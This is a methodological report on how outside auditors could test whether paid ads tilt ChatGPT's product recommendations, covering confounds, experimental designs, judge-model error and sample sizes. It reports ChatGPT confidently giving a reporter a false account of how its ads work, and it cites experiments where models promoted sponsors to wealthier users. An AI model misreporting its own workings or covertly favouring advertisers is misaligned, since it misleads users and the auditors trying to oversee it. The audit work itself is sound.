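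The ad system also chooses ads to suit the conversation, so the same topic can produce both an ad and a recommendation. *CHO-Bench* (Zhang, Fei and Xiao, 2026) reproduces a real example where someone asked ChatGPT how to build muscle. The answer discussed protein, and the ad below it was for high-protein meals from HelloFresh, a meal-kit company. Advertisers can strengthen this link with context hints. When Zhang and colleagues added hints to ads, the ads rose by an average of 0.56 to 1.16 places in the rankings, depending on the data set. The researchers used their own ranking models because they had no access to OpenAI's.

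An answer can affect which ad appears. When personalisation is on, OpenAI may use the current chat, including the model's replies, to choose ads. Earlier replies probably matter more than the latest one, which the model may still be writing when the search for an ad begins. If ChatGPT praises a mattress in its first reply and the maker's ad appears under the second, the answer may have influenced the ad. OpenAI's promise allows this, but an auditor who only counted how often a brand appeared in both answers and ads would mistake it for an ad influencing an answer, which the promise forbids.

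### How much popularity matters on its own

Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, measured how strongly AI search services favour well-known brands. They wrote 80 shopping questions in Italian, based on real Google searches about insurance, travel, sport, and fashion and beauty. They asked models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity these questions with web search on and off, and with and without a short description of the buyer. They repeated every combination ten times and got 19,200 answers, in which 1,176 brands appeared often enough to analyse. They measured a brand's popularity by how many people in Italy searched for its name on Google.

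Brands in the most popular fifth appeared 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand. At those ratios, if the average mattress brand appeared in 10% of answers, a famous one would appear in 14% to 28%. An auditor who compared famous advertisers with average brands could find a raw gap of 4 to 18 percentage points even if payment had no effect. The true gap between famous and obscure brands may be wider, because the analysis left out brands that the models almost never named.

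Letting the models search the web did not reduce popular brands' advantage. A brand appeared in 0.87 more answers per hundred for every tenfold increase in Google searches for its name with web search off, and 0.89 more with it on. One reason may be that a model can name famous brands in its searches before it has seen any results. In the travel questions, the first round of searches by OpenAI's model included 45% of the most popular brands it later recommended, against 7% of the least popular.

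Describing the buyer reduced the advantage of popularity somewhat. When the question came from someone who wanted to spend as little as possible, each tenfold increase in popularity brought 0.80 extra mentions per hundred answers, down from 0.98. Auditors could therefore ask about specific budgets and needs, which should make popularity less of a confounder.

Monaco and colleagues did not check which brands advertised, so their results are not evidence of paid influence. They also used the companies' programming interfaces, while OpenAI shows its ads only in ChatGPT. Popular brands may deserve some of their lead because their products are better or easier to buy.

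### Asking the assistant about its ads

Asking ChatGPT whether its advertisers influence it can't replace statistical tests, because ChatGPT can be wrong about its own advertising. In February 2026, a reporter from AdExchanger asked it why no ads were appearing. ChatGPT replied that ads ran only on mobile devices and that the reporter was using a web browser, and it produced a chart to explain this. An OpenAI spokesperson said the explanation was entirely untrue.

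A chat model cannot look up how the ad system works unless someone gives it that information, but it can still write a plausible answer without it. It would be no better at reporting a preference picked up in training. The auditor therefore can't treat the model's answer as evidence, whether it denies or admits favoring advertisers, and has to compare its recommendations instead.

### Five comparisons

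There are at least five ways to make that comparison. The table shows which of the five channels each method could reveal if the effect were large enough to measure.

| Comparison | Ad text in the model's input | System prompt | Retrieval | Training | Staff decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping brand names in a prompt | No | Only if run in ChatGPT itself | No | Yes | No |
| Advertisers and matched non-advertisers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | If they favour particular brands |
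| Before and after a campaign | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only across model releases | Rarely |
| Free accounts with and without ads | Yes | Only a rule limited to accounts with ads | Only a change limited to accounts with ads | No | No |
| Ads bought in random weeks | Yes | If the rule follows the current list of advertisers | If the ranking follows the current list of advertisers | No | No |

None of these comparisons would detect a decision to make ChatGPT more likely to talk about shopping in general, because such a change would not favour one brand over another.

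### Swapping brand names in a prompt

In this test, the auditor gives the model the same product information under different brand names. Monaco and colleagues did this in a second experiment, with web search off. They gave four models five product pages to rank, changing the brand and product names on one page but not the rest of its text. The page ranked 0.44 places higher on average under its real names than under invented ones. Rewriting the text to appeal to chatbots, while keeping the names and facts the same, raised the page by only about 0.02 places.

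The 0.44-place difference cannot measure the effect of payment, since the real brand is also better known than the invented one. Comparing an advertiser with an invented brand would have the same flaw. A fairer test would put the names of an advertiser and an equally well-known brand that doesn't advertise on a third company's page. When Monaco and colleagues put better-known and less-known real brands on another company's page, the difference was only 0.05 places and not statistically significant. If advertisers had a much larger advantage than this across many such pairs, fame would be an unlikely explanation.

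This test is best at finding a preference that a model acquired in training. When an auditor runs it through a programming interface, it misses the influence of ChatGPT's own system prompt, though the auditor could include that by pasting the same pages into ChatGPT. It also misses favouritism in retrieval, because the auditor supplies the pages. Adding an ad or an instruction would show only how the model responds to it, as in the flight and drug experiments.

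A preference for advertisers could still come from the training data, for example because their products had better reviews. The auditor could look for the same preference in a model that OpenAI trained before it sold ads. If only the newer model showed it, payment would be a more plausible cause, though the brands' reputations might have changed in the meantime. Maier and colleagues found that companies withdraw old models, so the auditor has to run the test while the older model is still available.

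### Advertisers and matched non-advertisers

The auditor can also ask ordinary shopping questions on accounts that show ads, and compare how often the assistant recommends each advertiser and a similar brand that doesn't advertise. This method covers the most channels because the auditor counts recommendations whatever their cause, but for the same reason it can't identify which channel is responsible.

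The weakness of matching brands is that the auditor can match them only on things that can be measured. Matching on popularity alone is not enough. Monaco and colleagues correlated a brand's popularity with how often a model named it in 24 combinations of model, subject and search setting, and the strongest correlation was 0.47, where 1 would be perfect. Popularity therefore leaves most of the variation in recommendations unexplained. Two mattress brands with equal search traffic could differ in price, reviews, stock or the quality of their product data, and any of these could also be related to advertising.

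The matching should also include coverage on other websites. For 36.2% of the brand mentions that Monaco and colleagues could check, the only retrieved sources that named the brand were third-party pages. A company with a good publicity department may be more likely both to appear on those pages and to buy ads.

The auditor should take all of these measurements from before the campaign. Suppose the ads double the number of people searching for a mattress brand. Matching on its new popularity would pair it with a brand that was always that popular, which is a stronger rival than it should be compared with. The estimated skew could then be too low, or even negative.

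### Before and after a campaign

Following the same brands over time removes any differences between them that stay constant, including ones that nobody has measured. An auditor records how often ChatGPT recommends a group of brands before they start advertising and again afterwards, and does the same for matched brands that never advertise. Subtracting one group's change from the other's is known as difference-in-differences. In a made-up example, the results might be:

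| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisers | 18% of answers | 24% | +6 points |
| Matched brands | 12% of answers | 16% | +4 points |
| Gap | 6 points | 8 points | +2 points |

The advertisers gained six points after they paid, but the matched brands gained four without paying, perhaps because a new version of ChatGPT named more brands per answer. The estimated effect of payment is therefore (24 − 18) − (16 − 12) = 2 points. Comparing only the later answers would show a gap of eight points, but the advertisers already led by six before they paid.

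This estimate depends on parallel trends, the assumption that the advertisers would also have gained four points if they hadn't paid. The auditor can't check this directly, because the advertisers did pay. If a product launch would have given them six points anyway, the true effect is zero.

The auditor can check this assumption indirectly by collecting answers for several weeks before the campaign. If the gap stayed near six points throughout, the assumption is more believable. If it was already widening, something other than the ads was helping the advertisers. A narrowing gap is also a warning, because a company might buy ads in response to its mattress dropping out of ChatGPT's answers, and a natural recovery would then look like an effect of the ads. The auditor can also repeat the calculation as if the campaign had begun a month earlier, which should give an effect close to zero.

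Iannelli and Ai show why these checks are worthwhile. They tested whether people visited a brand's website more often after an assistant named it. Visits did rise, but they had already been rising in the days before, while visits to similar brands that the assistant had not named stayed flat. Many of the mentions were phrases such as "your Netflix download", said to people who already used the service. The customers' existing interest had led to the mentions, so the mentions couldn't have caused all of it.

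They then limited the analysis to genuine recommendations made to people with no recent contact with the brand. This removed the earlier rise, but they point out that this was inevitable because they had excluded everyone with earlier visits. An auditor who studied only brands that ChatGPT had never recommended before their campaigns would get the same meaningless reassurance. Iannelli and Ai relied instead on the same people's behaviour two, three and four weeks earlier, and on brands in the same category that the response had left out. Even then, they say that without a randomised experiment they cannot rule out a sudden interest in one brand. An auditor faces the same difficulty when a brand launches a product.

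The estimated effect also depends on whether the auditor compares changes in percentage points or in proportion. In the example, the rises from 18% to 24% and from 12% to 16% are both increases of one-third, so a proportional comparison gives an estimated effect of zero. Neither scale is always right, so the auditor should choose one before seeing the results. Using matched brands that also start near 18% would be better still, because the two scales would then give similar estimates.

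Matched brands may also lose when advertisers gain. ChatGPT might name only three mattresses in an answer, so moving one up can push another out. If payment shifted one percentage point from the matched brands to the advertisers, the method would show an effect of two points, even though the advertisers gained only one. The auditor could instead compare the advertisers with brands from another category, but those brands' trends would be less likely to match the advertisers'.

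A before-and-after test can detect favouritism introduced through ad text, the system prompt or retrieval, provided the favouritism begins when the brand starts paying. It works less well for training, whose effects may not appear until a later model, and it misses any help a brand received before the auditor began collecting answers. OpenAI's gradual launch of ads allows another version of the test, because ads reached the United Kingdom months after the United States. An auditor with enough saved answers could check whether advertisers gained more in Britain after the launch than in countries that still had no ads. This comparison would remove the effect of a new model released everywhere at once, but it would also miss any favouritism that OpenAI had applied worldwide. Ads have since spread to many more countries, leaving fewer for comparison.

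### Free accounts with and without ads

Free users can turn ads off, so an auditor can compare ChatGPT's answers with and without ads on the same plan. This is better than comparing free accounts with paid ones, which may differ in other ways. The auditor should create pairs of similar accounts and randomly choose which one in each pair keeps its ads, because people who opt out on their own may have different habits. The auditor then asks the same question from both accounts at the same time. The brands' fame and publicity are the same for both accounts, so they can't explain a difference in the answers.

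The two settings differ in more than ads. According to OpenAI, accounts without ads have lower message limits and lose access to some tools, including image generation and deep research. The auditor should therefore stay below the lower limit and avoid questions that need those tools. Turning off ad personalisation is not a substitute, since ads still appear. Temporary chats have no ads, but they also don't use the account's memory, which could itself change the answers.

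Most conversations carry no ad, which makes an effect harder to see. Zhang and colleagues use a data set in which Lurie and colleagues recorded 3,602 ads in 127,801 American conversations, or about three ads per hundred conversations. If a leaked ad raised a brand's chance of a recommendation by ten percentage points, the average over all conversations would rise by no more than about 0.3 points. Keeping only the conversations in which an ad appeared would select for topics that suited the advertiser. It is safer to choose questions in advance that often attract ads and to keep every answer from both groups.

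The auditor should also ask a follow-up question, because ad text that entered the conversation by mistake would be more likely to affect the next reply than the current one. The auditor should write the follow-up in advance and use the same wording in both accounts so that the conversations stay comparable.

This test could reveal ad text leaking into the model's input, or a system prompt or search ranking that OpenAI used only for accounts with ads. But, like an ad holdout, it would miss a bias toward advertisers that affected all users. If a preference from training or a shared search index raised an advertiser's recommendation rate from 18% to 24%, the rate would be 24% in both groups of accounts, and the test would find no difference. A null result would support OpenAI's statement that going ad-free does not change how ChatGPT answers, but it would be weak evidence of answer independence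 as a whole.

### Ads bought in random weeks

The strongest way to separate payment from popularity is to choose at random who pays and when. An auditor could recruit ten small brands and randomly assign each one six of the next twelve weeks to advertise. Each brand is about as famous in its paid weeks as in its unpaid weeks, and random selection doesn't favor weeks with product launches. On average, then, any difference in recommendations between paid and unpaid weeks comes from the payment. The auditor also compares each brand with itself, so there is no need to find a perfect match for it.

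This test has become affordable. OpenAI sets a minimum budget of $25 a day for American advertisers, so six weeks of ads would cost about $1,050 per brand, or $10,500 for all ten. OpenAI calculates daily budgets over a week that runs from Sunday to Saturday, so it makes sense for the lottery to use the same weeks. Outside product-feed campaigns, advertisers can also target cities or postal codes, so the auditor could randomly select places as well as weeks. Comparing places would help to find effects of seeing the ad, but a secret boost for paying brands might apply across the country, and only comparing weeks would reveal that.

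OpenAI chooses ads by their expected relevance and results, so a brand that buys a campaign may find that its ads hardly run in a week when few conversations suit them. The auditor should still count that week as paid. Dropping it would leave only the paid weeks in which people were discussing the product, and the comparison would no longer be randomized. The number of views in Ads Manager can show whether a null result came from a campaign that barely ran.

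*When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) describes another audit that relied on buying ads. In that 2022 study of discrimination on Facebook, researchers placed job ads to see who received them. They advertised only real vacancies and collected no personal information about the people who clicked. An audit of ChatGPT should likewise use real products that people can buy.

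OpenAI's *Advertising Terms* (2026) make the experiment harder. Anyone who advertises on behalf of a brand needs a written agreement with it, so the auditor can't just pick mattress makers from a list. Advertisers may not disguise who they are or try to work out how the ad system operates. A ban on repetitive or automated queries in the advertising service might also cover a script that repeatedly queries ChatGPT and triggers ads. An advertiser needs OpenAI's permission to share its campaign data with any outsider except a contractor working on its behalf, which could prevent the auditor from publishing how often the ads ran. OpenAI can also refuse any campaign.

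In the simplest arrangement, the brands would buy ads through their own accounts, on a schedule the auditor draws. Nobody would have to hide their identity, and the campaigns would look like ordinary small ones. But the brands would all be volunteers, so they might not be typical of ChatGPT's advertisers.

Random ad purchases could reveal leaked ad text, as well as instructions or search rankings that OpenAI updates automatically as brands start and stop paying. They would not reveal slower changes made through training. If a brand kept its advantage after its ads stopped, it would also do well in its unpaid weeks, and the difference between paid and unpaid weeks would shrink. The auditor can leave a gap after each paid week to limit this, but the experiment will take longer.

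The auditor could learn more by asking the same questions on free accounts with and without ads during the experiment. If a brand gained in its paid weeks only on the accounts with ads, the likely causes would be leaked ad text or a rule limited to those accounts. If it gained equally on both kinds of account, the payment must have affected something they share, such as the search index or the system prompt.

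## How to measure a tilt towards advertisers, and how many answers it takes

An auditor who bought ads on a random schedule for twelve weeks would end up with thousands of answers about mattresses. To compare the weeks with ads to the weeks without, the auditor has to turn each answer into a number. Several reasonable ways of doing this can give conflicting results.

### What to count

The simplest score is 1 if the answer names the brand and 0 if it doesn't. The auditor can also record where the brand comes in the list, whether it is the single pick, how warmly the answer describes it, and whether the answer leaves out a high price or a known flaw. These scores should cover only the organic answer, because a brand appears on the screen more often when its ad is there.

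An auditor can only notice that an answer omits a product's flaw if they already know about the flaw, so they need a list of flaws from independent product tests. The Australian consumer group CHOICE, for example, runs its own accredited lab. CHOICE's *Can you trust AI to recommend products?* reports that chatbots suggested poorly performing appliances and potentially dangerous items. Chatbots can make such mistakes without any advertising, so the auditor has to check whether they omit a flaw more often when the product's maker is paying.

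For any of these scores, recommendation skew is the average difference between answers to the same questions with and without the payment:

S = (1/n) Σᵢ (Āᵢ − B̄ᵢ)

Here n is the number of questions, Āᵢ is the brand's average score on question i while its maker pays, and B̄ᵢ is its average while the maker doesn't. An auditor who can't control who pays would estimate B̄ᵢ from matched brands or earlier dates.

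In the made-up results below, the auditor collects 100 answers without payment and 100 with it, and the assistant's single pick is always the mattress it lists first. The two right-hand columns show two ways payment might help the advertiser.

| Score | Without payment | Payment adds mentions | Payment improves mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers naming the mattress | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| Average position when named | 2.25 | 2.40 | 1.75 |
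| Answers making it the single pick | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Position score (1 for first, ½ for second, ⅓ for third, 0 if absent) | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Mentions that leave out a known flaw | 50% | 50% | 75% |

When payment adds mentions, the mattress appears in ten more answers, always in third place, so its average position gets worse. An auditor who tracked only position would conclude that paying had hurt the brand. When payment improves mentions, the assistant picks the mattress twice as often and leaves out its flaw more often, but an auditor who counted only mentions would find no skew. The position score rises in both cases because it gives a zero to answers that omit the brand instead of ignoring them.

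The best score to use depends partly on the assistant. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, put 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. When ChatGPT recommended a product, it stated a preference in the first person 79% of the time, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. The single pick is therefore a useful score for ChatGPT, and probably the one closest to what a shopper acts on, but Gemini's answers would rarely contain one.

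### When another model does the scoring

Reading 13,000 answers would take people too long, so auditors usually have a language model score them. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues checked their scoring model against people on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Its scores matched people's well for which products were recommended (0.88), fairly well for whether an answer stated a first-person preference (0.78), and much less well for whether it had one main recommendation with alternatives (0.44). Each check covered only about 50 answers, but the results suggest that auditors should identify the single pick by explicit wording such as "my pick would be" rather than have the model judge the answer's overall structure.

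Scoring errors change the measured rate in a predictable way. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, write the relationship as

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

where θ is the true rate, p is the rate that the scorer reports, q₁ is the share of true cases it catches and q₀ is the share of other cases it correctly rejects. Suppose ChatGPT makes a mattress its pick in 20% of answers without payment and 22% with it, and the scorer catches 90% of picks and correctly rejects 95% of the rest. It will report 22% and 23.7%. The tilt has shrunk from 2 points to 1.7, and the auditor will need more answers to detect it.

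If the error rates are known, the auditor can recover the true rate with the formula

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

which turns the reported 22% back into 20%. Lee and colleagues estimate q₁ and q₀ from a sample that people have also labelled.

Errors that differ between the two groups are more dangerous because they can make a tilt appear where there is none. If the true pick rate was 20% in both paid and unpaid weeks, but the scorer wrongly counted a pick in 7% of the other answers from paid weeks and only 5% of those from unpaid weeks, it would report a tilt of 1.6 points. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that the correction can then make the estimate worse. He compared two models on biology questions using a judge that was much better at marking one model's answers than the other's. When he applied one set of error rates to both, the corrected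 estimate put the wrong model ahead with high confidence.

Fiedler recommends measuring the scorer's accuracy separately for each group and reporting the difference. This is sound advice, but telling a 5% error rate from a 7% one would take about 2,200 hand-labelled answers per group. For the main result, it is probably better to search for brand names with ordinary software and check a sample by hand, using the model only to score tone and omissions.

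The auditor should also hide who advertises from the scorer, whether the scorer is a model or a person. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that judge models scored the same selections 0.29 to 0.57 points higher when a label attributed them to the judge itself instead of to another source. A sponsorship label might have a different effect, but the auditor can easily avoid the risk by cutting out the ad unit, replacing brand names with codes, and shuffling the answers from paid and unpaid weeks together. The codes also keep the scorer from favoring familiar brands.

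Collecting more answers won't fix a badly chosen scorer. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports that the usual margins of error were 53% to 70% too small in its applications because they ignored the choice of judge model and the wording of the judge's instructions. An auditor should score at least part of the data with several judges and several sets of instructions.

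### How much answers vary

The best-known test of how much recommendations change when a question is repeated comes from marketing. Rand Fishkin of the research firm SparkToro and Patrick O'Donnell of Gumshoe.ai had 600 volunteers put 12 questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search tools, and collected 2,961 responses. The questions covered products such as chef's knives and headphones, as well as cancer hospitals and science fiction novels. The volunteers ran each question 60 to 100 times per assistant, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query*.

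Two runs of the same prompt returned the same list of brands less than 1% of the time, and the same list in the same order about one time in a thousand, according to Search Engine Land's *AI recommendation lists repeat less than 1% of the time*. Some lists had two or three items and others more than ten. Lists varied less in small markets, where there are fewer brands to choose from.

The share of answers naming a given brand varied much less than the lists did. Communicate's *AI brand recommendations vary, marketers warned on tracking tools* reports that the three most frequently named brands appeared, on average, in 64% of ChatGPT's answers, 73% of Claude's and 68% of Google's. Fishkin and O'Donnell also asked 142 people to write their own prompts about headphones for a travelling relative. Almost no two prompts were alike, yet Bose, Sony, Sennheiser and Apple each appeared in 55% to 77%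 of the 994 responses.

The test has not been peer-reviewed, and Gumshoe sells tools for tracking brands in AI answers. But Fishkin disclosed this, said he had expected such tracking to prove "pointless", and published the raw data. The volunteers kept their normal settings, which is a bigger limitation for an auditor because some of the variation may come from their past chats rather than chance.

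Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues removed that possibility by using logged-out sessions with fresh browser profiles for ChatGPT and Gemini. They asked each question three times and measured the overlap between two answers as the number of products in both divided by the number in either. The overlap averaged 0.42 for AI Overviews, 0.29 for Gemini and 0.18 for ChatGPT. At 0.18, two answers that each name five products share one or two of them. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the method counts "Apple iPhone 14" and "iPhone 14" as different products.

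ChatGPT's answers to the same question differed from one another about as much as they differed from AI Overviews' answers. For 27% to 40% of questions, depending on the assistant, the three answers also disagreed on whether to call any product the best. Someone who asked ChatGPT the same question before and after a campaign could easily see the advertiser appear only in the later answer by chance.

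### Why the developer interface is not enough

Repeating a question thousands of times is far easier through a developer interface, or API, than through the app. But the app adds its own instructions, search and other software, so the two can give different answers.

For *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent the same test questions to the API and chatbot versions of seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They sent each question to both versions within seconds, with personalisation off. The API versions scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average and were slightly more consistent. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the gap was 4.6 points, about the same as the difference between two successive ChatGPT models tested through the API.

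To make the API behave more like the app, they then added system prompts that had circulated publicly. This made the API's answers about as inconsistent as the app's but hardly changed the accuracy gap. Changing the settings for randomness and reasoning didn't reliably close the gap either. Part of it may exist because the companies run slightly different models in the app and the API, which outsiders can't check.

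The difference is larger for shopping questions, at least in the sources. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent each question to the API a fraction of a second after the app answered. ChatGPT's app and API shared only 12% of their displayed websites on average, while two answers from the app shared 26%. Chance variation in the app therefore doesn't explain the whole difference. The researchers couldn't confirm that the app and the API were using the same model.

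A fixed gap between app and API results would cancel out when an auditor compared advertisers with other brands, but a gap that varied from brand to brand would not. If the app's search favoured retailers' pages and the API's favoured manufacturers' pages, for instance, brands that sell mainly through their own websites could do better in the API. Results from the API are good evidence about how a model treats text in its input, but an auditor needs the app to find out what ChatGPT's users see.

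### How many answers an audit needs

The number of answers depends on how small a tilt the auditor wants to detect. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no tilt (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, includes the standard calculation for two percentages. If p₀ is the naming rate without payment and p₁ the rate with it, each group needs

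n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a rise from 20% to 30%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 290 answers per group. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, a tilt one-fifth as large needs more than twenty times as many answers.

| Naming rate without payment | Naming rate with payment | Answers per group |
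|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 290 |
| 20% | 22% | 6,500 |
| 20% | 20.3% | 280,000 |
| 64% | 66% | 8,900 |
| 0.5% | 0.7% | 23,400 |

A ten-point effect of leaked ad text becomes a 0.3-point rise when averaged over all conversations, because most carry no ad. The 64% row is for a brand as prominent as the leading brands in Fishkin and O'Donnell's test. The last row matches the effect of advertising that Reuter and Zitzewitz estimated at *Money* magazine.

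Detecting the rise from 20% to 22% requires 13,000 answers across the two groups. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 queries every three hours to avoid burdening the companies and triggering bot detection. At that rate, collecting the answers would take about 11 days. Detecting the 0.3-point rise would take more than 15 months, and OpenAI would almost certainly change the model during that time.

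### The cost of repeating the same prompts

The formula assumes that every answer is independent. Answers to the same prompt aren't, because some prompts almost always bring up a certain brand and others almost never do. If each prompt gets m answers with a correlation of ρ between them, and the two groups use different prompts, the auditor has to multiply the sample size by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 20 answers per prompt and a correlation of 0.3 between answers to the same prompt, the number of answers needed is multiplied by 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so 290 becomes about 1,900 and 6,500 becomes about 43,500. The 0.3 is an assumption, and the auditor should estimate the correlation in a small pilot. Ignoring it would make the margin of error far too small, and the auditor might report a tilt that came from the choice of prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that allowing for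 related questions tripled the margin of error on one reading test.

Using more prompts and repeating each one fewer times reduces the penalty. With three answers per prompt, the multiplier falls to 1.6. Repetition still helps when prompts are scarce. In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, increasing the answers per question from one to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. By the same formula, unlimited repetition would only reduce it to about 6.6.

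Using the same prompts in both groups works much better. If a question about firm mattresses favours one brand, it does so with and without the payment, and the effect mostly disappears when the auditor subtracts one rate from the other. In the example with 20 answers per prompt, the multiplier becomes

0.7 + 6(1 − r)

where r is the correlation between a prompt's naming rates in the two groups. If r is 0.9, the multiplier is 1.3, and the auditor needs about 8,450 answers per group instead of 43,500. If payment raised the rate by the same amount on every prompt, r would be 1 and the multiplier only 0.7. Pairing helps less when payment has a large effect on some questions and none on others.

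All the answers about one brand in one week share that week's reviews and news, so they can be correlated even when prompts are paired. The experiment with randomly chosen ad weeks has 120 brand-weeks, from ten brands over twelve weeks. With 100 answers per brand-week, a correlation of just 0.01 between answers in the same brand-week would roughly double the sample needed. Past a certain point, the auditor gains more from recruiting another brand than from asking another thousand questions.

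### How to show that a tilt is small

With 290 answers per group and a 20% naming rate in both, an audit would find no significant difference, but the 90% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −5.5 to +5.5 points. OpenAI could favour its advertisers by four points and an audit of this size would still find no significant difference fairly often.

For an equivalence test, the auditor first sets a bound, such as two points in either direction, and then calculates the 90% confidence interval for the skew. If the whole interval lies between −2 and +2, the data support the claim that any tilt is smaller than two points, with at most a 5% chance of reaching this conclusion when the tilt is really two points or more. Otherwise, the auditor can't make the claim. The auditor needs about 6,900 independent answers per group to have an 80% chance of being able to make the claim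 when there is no tilt.

A very large audit could find a tilt that is real but smaller than the two-point limit. With 50,000 independent answers per group, for example, a measured skew of 0.8 points would be statistically significant and well inside that limit. The auditor should report both facts. OpenAI's promise has no exception for small effects, so this result would not confirm that ads do not influence answers.

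Random scoring errors shrink the measured tilt, which makes an equivalence test easier to pass. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) addresses the same problem in a related task, certifying that a model's failure rate is below a safety threshold. Its test allows for the judge's mistakes.

The auditor can also test the whole procedure on known cases. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) did this for a method of measuring whether retraining had made models less safe. Kaplan compared two sets of answers from an unchanged model, which should show no difference, and then retrained models on varying amounts of harmful advice to see how small a change the method could detect. An auditor could do something similar through an API by instructing the model to favour one mattress. If the instruction raised the share of answers naming that mattress from 20% to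 60%, adding it to one conversation in 20 would create a tilt of two percentage points. An audit that couldn't detect this tilt couldn't rule out a similar one in ChatGPT.

### Testing many brands, and registering the plan

An audit of 100 advertisers at the 5% level would flag about five of them by chance even if OpenAI favoured none. Holm's method limits the chance of even one false accusation to at most 5%. The smallest p-value must be below 0.05%, the next below 5%/99, and so on until an advertiser misses its threshold. Detecting a rise from 20% to 22% at the strictest threshold would take about 15,500 answers per group.

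The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient than Holm's. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the brands an auditor flags, so a list of 20 flagged brands might include one false alarm. Wang and colleagues used it for their 63 comparisons of systems and tests. The method suits a search for brands that deserve a closer look, whereas Holm's is better for publicly accusing OpenAI of favouring a named company.

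Testing the average skew across all advertisers first makes sense because it takes one test and uses all the data. But an average can hide a tilt in a few product categories. In Kaplan, for example, a single overall safety score would have missed changes that affected only some kinds of behaviour.

With five scores, 100 brands and several ways to match them, an auditor who looked long enough would find something that resembled a tilt. A company could also search for an analysis that made a tilt disappear. To guard against both, the auditor should register a plan with a public archive before collecting any answers. The plan should fix the main score, the prompts, the list of brands, the equivalence bound, the rules for discarding answers and the date on which collection stops. The date matters because someone who checks the results every day and stops at the first significant one will raise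 a false alarm far more than 5% of the time. The archive should keep the prompts sealed until the audit is over, so that OpenAI can't prepare for them.

### How small a tilt would still matter

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which about 2% of ChatGPT conversations asked for product or service recommendations. If a billion people each had five conversations a week (an assumption for illustration), 100 million conversations a week would ask for recommendations. A tilt of one percentage point would add advertisers to a million answers a week that would not otherwise have included them. Someone who asked for one recommendation a week would get such an answer about once every two years.

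Whether this matters depends on who is harmed. If the advertised mattress is about as good as the one it replaced, the user loses little, as seems to have happened to readers of the personal finance magazines. The rival it replaced is worse off, and so is a user who gets a worse or more expensive product. The same tilt also matters more to an obscure brand. One extra percentage point is a small gain for a brand that ChatGPT names in 64% of answers, but it would triple the exposure of one it names in 0.5%.

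A bound of one point seems a reasonable target for an outside audit of well-known brands, with a separate proportional limit for obscure ones. Testing the one-point bound would take about 27,000 independent answers per group, or six to seven weeks at Wang and colleagues' pace. A bound of a tenth of a point would still allow 100,000 altered answers a week. Testing it would take about 2.7 million answers per group, which an outside team would need more than 12 years to collect at the same pace. Under the same assumptions, ChatGPT would handle that many product conversations in less than ten hours.

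## What measurements of live assistants have found

As of December 2026, there seems to be no published study of any size that compares an assistant's answers about brands that advertise with its answers about brands that don't. Pouryousef and colleagues, writing in November, knew of only one audit of the ads in a deployed chatbot, which examined the ads and who saw them. Marketing firms have collected much more data. Their data doesn't show that OpenAI's firewall works, although some of their counts look like evidence that it does. Nor does it show that OpenAI reshaped ChatGPT's answers before it sold any ads, although one of their analyses looks like evidence of that.

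### The sock puppet audit of ChatGPT

Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaé Metaxa published *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads* on 5 August 2026, and it appeared in the proceedings of an AI ethics conference. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, they created 91 accounts to imitate users from different income and racial groups, based on the demographics of real neighbourhoods. They used 335 prompts in more than 127,000 conversations with ChatGPT and recorded 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers. Retailers and information companies placed about 57% of the ads, most of which promoted a company rather than a particular product.

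Accounts from lower-income neighbourhoods were more likely to see ads, whatever their race. For each extra $1,000 of median household income, the odds of seeing an ad were about 2% lower (an odds ratio of 0.98). If that holds across a wide range of incomes, an account from a neighbourhood $50,000 richer would have roughly a third of the odds, which could mean one ad per hundred conversations instead of three. The researchers found no significant link with race, but their sample was too small to rule one out. They couldn't explain the link with income, though advertisers may have targeted poorer users or the accounts' conversations may have differed.

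An auditor of the answers has to account for how wealthy each user seems. An account that seems poor may see more ads and also get recommendations for cheaper mattresses because they suit the user. If budget brands advertise heavily, accounts that saw many ads could then get more recommendations for advertisers' products than accounts that saw few, even if payment had no effect on the answers. The auditor should still include richer accounts, because models in the flight-booking experiment promoted sponsors more often to well-off users.

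The audit, as quoted by Communicate Online, also found that the ads were "clearly separated from the LLM's response text". This is good independent evidence for OpenAI's claim about where ads appear, but it doesn't show how ChatGPT wrote the text above them. Neither Communicate Online nor Pouryousef and colleagues mention any test of whether the ads influenced the answers. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, an October article by three of the four researchers (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026), also concerns who sees the ads.

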